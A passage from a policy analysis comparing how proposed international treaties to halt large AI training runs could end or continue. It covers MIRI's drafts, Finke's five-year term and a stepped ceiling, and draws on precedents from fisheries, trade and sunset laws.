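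Defenders of the draft reply that it sets up a body that can change the limits, and could raise them once developers had made a credible case that a larger system would be safe. They think anything more specific would be guesswork, and that people who know more should decide later. In the meantime, safety researchers who needed more computing power could ask for an exemption, and both MIRI drafts allow exemptions for safety evaluations.

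Scher and colleagues do suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI cautiously.

The paper suggests that world leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, but this is in its discussion and not in the draft agreement, so the conditions would bind nobody. The paper also sketches six stages of cooperation. The last two are for solving the problems of superintelligence and then building it safely, but the paper gives no test for moving from one to the other.

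The defenders are right that the halt could end, but the critics have reason to doubt that it would end at the right time. The whaling commission also had the power to set new limits, and its moratorium included a deadline for members to consider doing so. Neither MIRI draft sets a deadline for the Executive Council to consider a higher limit.

Leaving the conditions out makes the halt easier to negotiate, because governments could agree that the race is too dangerous without first agreeing on what would make superintelligence safe. If Anyone Builds It omits a shared plan for AI's future for much the same reason, describing such a plan as an extra difficult step.

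### Finke's five-year term

Finke proposes that governments settle the conditions for relaxing the halt while it is in force, by a deadline. He bases this on a comparison of ways to end a halt, using four criteria. *Accuracy* is how closely the condition for relaxing the halt tracks the real danger, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. *Verifiability* is how easily everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition. *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom governments keep to change their minds, and *precedent* is how well similar provisions have worked in earlier treaties.

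He considers accuracy the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He rates a fixed time limit high on the two least important criteria, verifiability and precedent, but medium on sovereignty and low on accuracy. He rates conditions based on progress in safety research and society's readiness for AI high on accuracy, medium on sovereignty and verifiability, and low on precedent.

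Finke proposes a halt that would end after five years. During that time, a new organization would draft conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would then have to accept these conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the halt by two years or terminate it.

The idea of leaving the difficult part until later comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research before they had agreed on any binding cuts. Because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, Finke would start the restrictions immediately and defer only the conditions for relaxing them.

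A government could also leave Finke's halt on four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events. That notice period is short, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. He worries that a country outside the halt might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up, and members would then need to leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could do this, he would omit the withdrawal clause. MIRI starts from the same danger but wants members to stop the outsider instead of racing it, so its proposal can make leaving slow and burdensome.

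### If one major power refuses both options

The United States or China might reject the proposed conditions and also refuse a two-year extension. Finke does not say what happens if the parties agree on neither an extension nor termination. He recommends that the halt end after five years, so presumably it would lapse.

That reading favours whichever government is keener to resume training. Suppose the new organization proposes conditions that would probably take six more years to meet, and the ambitious government says it will accept only weaker ones that would take one year. If the halt ended when talks failed, the cautious government would do better to accept one more year than to get no further halt. If the halt instead continued after failed talks, the ambitious government would face a ban with no end in sight, and it would do better to accept the six years.

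If the halt lapses by default, a cautious government gains nothing by rejecting the organization's conditions as too weak. If the other side also refused an extension, the government would have neither conditions nor a halt, so it would probably have to vote for rules it thought unsafe. The organization's staff would know this and might write weak conditions from the start to avoid a refusal.

The two-year extension does not remove the problem, because the ambitious government must agree to the extension too. It could ask for something in return, such as a higher limit, and then make the same threats in year seven. Meanwhile, it could add to its stock of chips, which would make the threats more credible.

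Finke suggests that, if unanimity seems unlikely, the treaty could name a smaller group of signatories whose agreement is enough to move to the next phase. A refusing government in that group could still block the move. If it were outside the group, the others could adopt the conditions without it and the halt would continue in law, but it could then announce its withdrawal and be free of the treaty in four months. Naming a smaller group would stop a minor country from blocking an agreement, but would do little against the United States or China.

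### Earlier treaties, plans and public appeals

The idea of a pause became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't pause quickly. No leading company paused. The letter set only a minimum length and did not name anyone to decide when the pause should end.

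Later that year Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with a global cap on the computation used to train AI. The cap started at 10²⁴ operations, as in MIRI's drafts. The treaty had no expiry date, and governments could leave on six months' notice under the usual condition about supreme interests. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the cap, but the draft included no voting rule for changing it.

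Under Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty, a new international agency could lift the cap after finding compelling evidence that the agency itself could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The treaty would only oblige governments to negotiate in good faith to create this agency. If those negotiations stalled, as the whaling commission's talks on inspection did, the cap could stay in place because there would be no agency to lift it.

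*A Narrow Path*, a policy plan that Miotti and three colleagues published in 2024, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. That is the minimum time the restrictions are meant to last, not an expiry date. Negotiators would have to be careful with the number, because a treaty with a fixed term of twenty years would commit its parties to ending the restrictions then.

An October 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public also strongly supported building it.

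The statement did not define either condition or name a judge. Consensus may be especially hard to establish. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. If that share fell to 15 percent, supporters of resuming could call this a broad consensus, and opponents could reply that about one expert in seven still feared a catastrophe. A treaty that used the statement's wording would need a body to settle such arguments, and whoever chose its members would have much of the power to end the ban.

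The table lists the terms of the draft agreements and the two public appeals. The default given for Finke's halt, that it lapses if the parties reach no agreement, is an assumption.

| Proposal | Term | Default | Decision rule | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's web draft (If Anyone Builds It) | Unlimited | Continues | A Council majority can change the limits; every party must accept an amendment | 12 months' notice, and surrender or disabling of chips |
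| MIRI's US–China draft (Scher and colleagues) | Unlimited | Continues | The United States and China must both agree | 12 months' notice, and surrender or disabling of chips |
| Finke | Five years | Lapses | The parties must agree on conditions or a two-year extension; a named group could decide instead | Four months' notice |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | None stated | Continues | A future agency could lift the cap; no voting rule for the yearly conference | Six months' notice |
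| 2023 open letter | At least six months | None stated | None stated | None; the pause was voluntary |
| 2025 statement | Until both conditions are met | Continues | Scientific consensus and public support, with no named judge | None stated |

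## Clauses that combine an expiry date with continuation

Drafters of an AI halt can combine expiry and continuation in one clause. Other treaties and national laws do this in several ways, though some of the combinations below have no known precedent.

### Renewal unless a party objects

The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement bans commercial fishing in the international waters around the North Pole. Nobody has fished there commercially, because until recently ice covered the area all year. The ten parties are the European Union and nine states, including the United States, Russia and China. The treaty took effect on 25 June 2021 for an initial term of sixteen years. Under Article 13, it then continues for five years at a time unless a party formally objects (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*).

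In *The Arctic Fisheries Agreement Enters into Force*, David Balton, the American diplomat who chaired the negotiations, describes the length as a compromise. The five countries whose waters surround the area wanted a longer ban, while the European Union and the Asian parties, whose fleets look for new places to fish, wanted a shorter one.

The clause gives each group a veto at a different time. During the first term, the parties decide by consensus whether to start replacing the ban with rules for a fishery, so Norway or Canada alone can hold up that decision. When the term ends in 2037, a single objection from Japan or China would end the agreement.

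A party can also withdraw at any time on six months' notice, and the ban then continues for the others. A government that only wanted to fish would do better to withdraw than to object to renewal, since the ban would still bind its rivals. Objecting to renewal is more useful as a threat, because it would end the treaty for every party.

The timing rules could let a party object just before a period ends. A party may object in writing at least six months before the end of the period, or in person at the last meeting before it ends. *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working* (Balton, 2026) reports that the parties have met every year since 2022, with Russian experts attending each time. The 2026 meeting took place on 16 and 17 June. If the parties also meet in mid-June 2037, one of them could object about a week before the first term runs out. Such short notice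 would hardly matter for fishing, but an AI developer that had secretly prepared a large training run could gain a long lead. An AI halt would be safer if objections had to arrive in writing at least a year before the period ends.

Nobody will know whether the Arctic clause works until the first renewal date. The treaty also had an easier start than an AI halt would. Calderwood and Ulmer argue in *The central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium* (2023) that governments can restrict fishing much more easily before a fishery exists. They contrast the Arctic with the "Loophole", an area of international water in the Barents Sea where Icelandic boats had found a lucrative fishery. Iceland's fleet had far less to lose than AI companies do now, yet diplomatic pressure on Iceland failed while the fish lasted, and the countries involved reached an agreement only in 1999, after the catch had collapsed.

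Negotiators could prevent a single party from ending the halt by requiring, say, 34 objections from 100 parties. This amounts to a two-thirds vote for renewal in which silence counts as a yes, so absent delegates could not cause the halt to end. But the halt could continue for decades without anyone discussing whether it was still needed.

### Whether an expiry date produces a real review

Requiring a vote is the obvious way to make governments reconsider a halt. National legislatures have long done this with temporary laws, which expire unless lawmakers renew them. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) traces the case for such laws to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the two-year limit on army funding in the US Constitution. Hamilton argued that Congress would have to debate the army at least that often, and that the opposition could use each debate to warn the public.

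After 1976, about half of American states passed laws under which government agencies expired unless legislators reviewed and renewed them. Gersen finds that the reviews took up a lot of officials' time for uncertain benefits and soon fell out of favour. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* is more positive, but it also suggests that the early reviews dealt with the weakest agencies and that later ones became routine as agencies learned to survive them. The paper associates these laws with a 27 percent rise in a state's income per person within ten years. That estimate is hard to believe, and the institute acknowledges that it shrinks when the comparison is limited to well-matched states.

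Renewal can become a habit even when the law is controversial. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) cites the legal scholars John Finn and John Ip, who found that legislatures often extended temporary counterterrorism laws without further deliberation. Motsenok and her colleagues asked Israelis whether security agents should be allowed to use physical force in interrogations. Respondents were more willing to extend an existing policy of this kind than to approve a new one. They were also more willing to approve a temporary version when it appeared as a compromise between rejecting the policy and making it permanent. So a time limit may make a restriction easier to adopt without making it much more likely to end. The respondents were members of the public, however, and legislators might behave differently.

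There is also evidence from the US Congress that time limits help a measure pass. In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) estimated the average effect of an expiry clause on a bill's chances of passing at sixty percent, and at about twenty percent for the bills that actually had one. To separate cause from effect, they assumed that the number of children a legislator has affects whether a bill is temporary but does not otherwise affect whether it passes. That assumption is questionable, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

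But lawmakers do let temporary laws expire. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary laws in a large study of Israel's parliament expired, although he found little sign that lawmakers had used them to experiment or to regulate better. The US Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. When provisions of the Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law passed after the attacks of September 2001, were due to expire, Congress first gave itself more time with a three-month extension and then renewed most of them in March 2006.

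An expiry date therefore forces a decision but does not ensure that anyone studies the question first. The legal scholar Kysar (2011) argues that such dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. They do shift power, however, and the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset reviews as a bargaining tool that lets legislators credibly threaten agencies and so limit the executive branch's influence.

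Governments might renew an AI halt out of habit, as legislators do with counterterrorism laws, but probably only while neither the United States nor China badly wanted to end it. A legislature can renew a law over the minority's objections, whereas a halt needs the cooperation of rival powers.

### A conference that can choose only the length

A treaty could require a conference to extend the halt but let it choose for how long. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's extension clause came close to this, though lawyers never agreed on what would happen if the conference deadlocked.

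Counting a vote for a longer extension as support for the shorter ones too would avoid the deadlock. This is an illustration, not a published proposal. Suppose the conference may extend the halt by one, two or five years. Of 100 parties, 40 want five years, 15 want two, and 45 want the shortest extension possible. Those who want five years presumably prefer two to one, so 55 parties support at least two years, and the halt is extended by two. If neither two nor five years has majority support, the halt automatically continues for one year.

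This clause protects a halt from neglect and prevents a minority from ending the halt by blocking a decision. But the 45 opponents could never end the halt, even if they became a majority, because the shortest extension the conference can choose is one year. A leading power in that position would probably withdraw. The treaty could allow the conference to choose zero years after, say, the third extension, but the parties would then face the same arguments about defaults a few years later.

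### Different defaults for different parts

Some parts of a halt could continue indefinitely while others lapse unless the parties renew them. The US Constitution treats the army this way, giving Congress a permanent power to keep one but not letting it fund the army for more than two years at a time. Opponents of a large army don't need to repeal anything if they can refuse to fund it.

An AI halt could continue the ban on large training runs by default but require regular votes to renew emergency orders, inspection powers and numerical limits. Regular votes suit emergency orders because officials issue them quickly and sometimes on little evidence. Under MIRI's drafts, urgent changes to the limits lapse after thirty days unless they are approved.

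This kind of split is riskier for inspections, since Russia used one to remove the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. Tying permits to inspections would be one safeguard. If the inspectors' mandate lapsed, any training run that required supervision would be illegal until the parties restored the mandate. A government whose developers depended on such runs would hurt them by blocking renewal. The safeguard would not deter a government that planned to cheat, because that government would gain more from the inspectors' absence than it lost in permits.

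Numerical limits need a fallback number, since a ban on training above a ceiling has no effect if the ceiling has expired. If the previous ceiling stays in force, governments that want a looser halt can refuse to update it, because better algorithms will allow more capable models to be trained under the same ceiling. The treaty could instead keep pace with those algorithms by cutting the ceiling by two-thirds every year unless the parties voted otherwise, so that governments that wanted a looser halt would have to win a vote.

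### A lifting threshold that falls with time

Another option is to keep a persistence default but make the halt easier to lift as it gets older. No known AI proposal includes such a rule, so the numbers below are illustrative. Lifting the halt might take 80 of 100 parties in year five, 70 in year seven, 60 in year nine and 51 from year eleven. If 62 parties wanted to lift it, they would succeed in year nine. Under a permanent threshold of 80, any 21 parties could keep the halt in force indefinitely.

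The whaling moratorium suggests the appeal and danger of this rule. If the threshold for changing catch limits had fallen to a simple majority by 2006, the members who declared the moratorium unnecessary that year, by one vote, might have been able to set new quotas. The opposing majority in 2018 could then have returned those quotas to zero. Whale populations can often recover from a few years of limited hunting, but governments might be unable to withdraw an AI system that developers had trained and copied during a similar gap. A one-vote majority is therefore a poor basis for letting training resume.

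A falling threshold would also encourage opponents to wait. Gersen observes that people seldom work to repeal a law that will soon expire. Likewise, governments with 62 votes in year seven would have little reason to offer concessions for eight more votes that they would not need two years later, and they could buy chips while they waited.

Counting votes would still not settle a dispute between the United States and China. A separate rule could require both countries to agree to lift the halt during the first ten years. After that, the agreement of either one and a majority of the other parties would be enough. Neither country could then block the lifting indefinitely on its own, but each would know the date from which its rival might lift the halt.

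### A transition after a failed vote

A failed renewal need not end a treaty at once. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada took effect in 2020 with a term of sixteen years, but the three governments had to decide after six years whether to extend it. Xinhua's *Mexico to formally seek 16-year USMCA extension* (2026) quotes Mexico's economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, on what would happen if one of them refused: "Your worst-case scenario is that it continues for 10 years."

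The United States refused to extend the North American trade agreement on 1 July 2026. The three governments will now review it every year (eNCA, *US refuses to extend North America trade pact in current form*, 2026). It will remain in force until 2036 and then expire unless they agree to extend it (CBS News, *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*, 2026). A refusal therefore starts ten years of further bargaining rather than ending the agreement immediately.

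Relations have been tense despite this. *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that by November the United States was taxing about $20 billion of Canadian goods at 50 percent. Any of the three countries can also leave on six months' notice, so the ten years are assured only for governments that want to stay.

The trade agreement keeps its terms unchanged until it expires. An AI halt that did the same would only postpone the jump in capability and give developers longer to prepare for it, so a transition would have to raise the ceiling in steps.

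In the earlier example of a fixed ceiling with chips doubling every year, developers could carry out a run 32 times the ceiling by year five. If renewal then fails, the treaty raises the ceiling fourfold at once and fourfold again each year. In year eight the ceiling reaches 256 times its original level, which is the largest run the chips then allow, so the halt no longer restricts anyone. By then, researchers will have had a chance to study three intermediate generations of models.

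The size of the steps determines how quickly the ceiling catches up with chip growth. If chips grew 3.3-fold a year, as they have recently, a ceiling that rose fourfold a year would take about 24 years to catch up, so a transition meant to end the halt gradually would barely end it. Tenfold steps would catch up in about four years, but each would be a larger increase. Since nobody can predict chip growth when the treaty is signed, the treaty could define each step as a share of the remaining gap.

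### One halt under four clauses

In a hypothetical five-year halt with 100 parties, 55 want the halt to continue and 45, including one of the two leading powers, want it to end. Changing the default takes 67 votes, any party can leave on twelve months' notice, and chips double every year.

Under a pure lapse clause, the 55 supporters are fewer than the 67 required, so the halt ends in year five. Both leading powers can then immediately train models with 32 times as much computation as before.

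Under a pure persistence clause, the 45 opponents fall short and the halt continues. The opposing power must then decide whether to leave. If it gives notice in year five, it is free of the halt in year six, when its chips allow a run 64 times the ceiling. The other leading power would probably follow, so the halt might last only a year longer and end with a bigger jump.

In this case, automatic renewal gives the same result as a lapse clause because the opposing power objects. Requiring 34 objections to block renewal would not change the result, since 45 governments want to end the halt.

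With a lapse clause and a stepped transition, renewal fails, but the ceiling rises only fourfold in year five and reaches 16 times its original level in year six. The opposing power could still withdraw, but in year six this would let it train models only four times as large as it could by staying, compared with 64 times as large under a pure persistence clause. It might well decide that this advantage was too small to justify the blame or the risk that its rival would leave too.

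| Clause | Ending by neglect | Capture by a holdout | Rush at the deadline | Ban that outlives its reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure lapse | Likely if parties are absent or distracted | 34 parties can block renewal | Severe | Unlikely |
| Pure persistence | Very unlikely | 34 parties can block lifting | Mild, unless a power is expected to leave | Likely |
| Renewal unless one party objects | Unlikely | Any one party can end the halt | Severe if an objection seems likely | Possible if nobody bothers to object |
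| Lapse with a stepped transition | Possible, but slow enough to correct | 34 parties can block renewal, but with less to threaten | Moderate | Unlikely if the steps outpace chip growth |

The transition also reduces what a holdout can demand. The cautious government in the earlier bargaining example might concede nearly 10 units to renew a halt that would otherwise lapse. If the transition alone gave it 4 of those units, it would concede at most 6. Developers would still buy chips in advance, because each step lets them use more of the chips they own.

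Several of these results depend on the 67-vote rule. If 51 votes were enough, the halt would continue under every clause except the one that lets a single party object, and the halt's supporters would have to persuade the opposing power not to withdraw.
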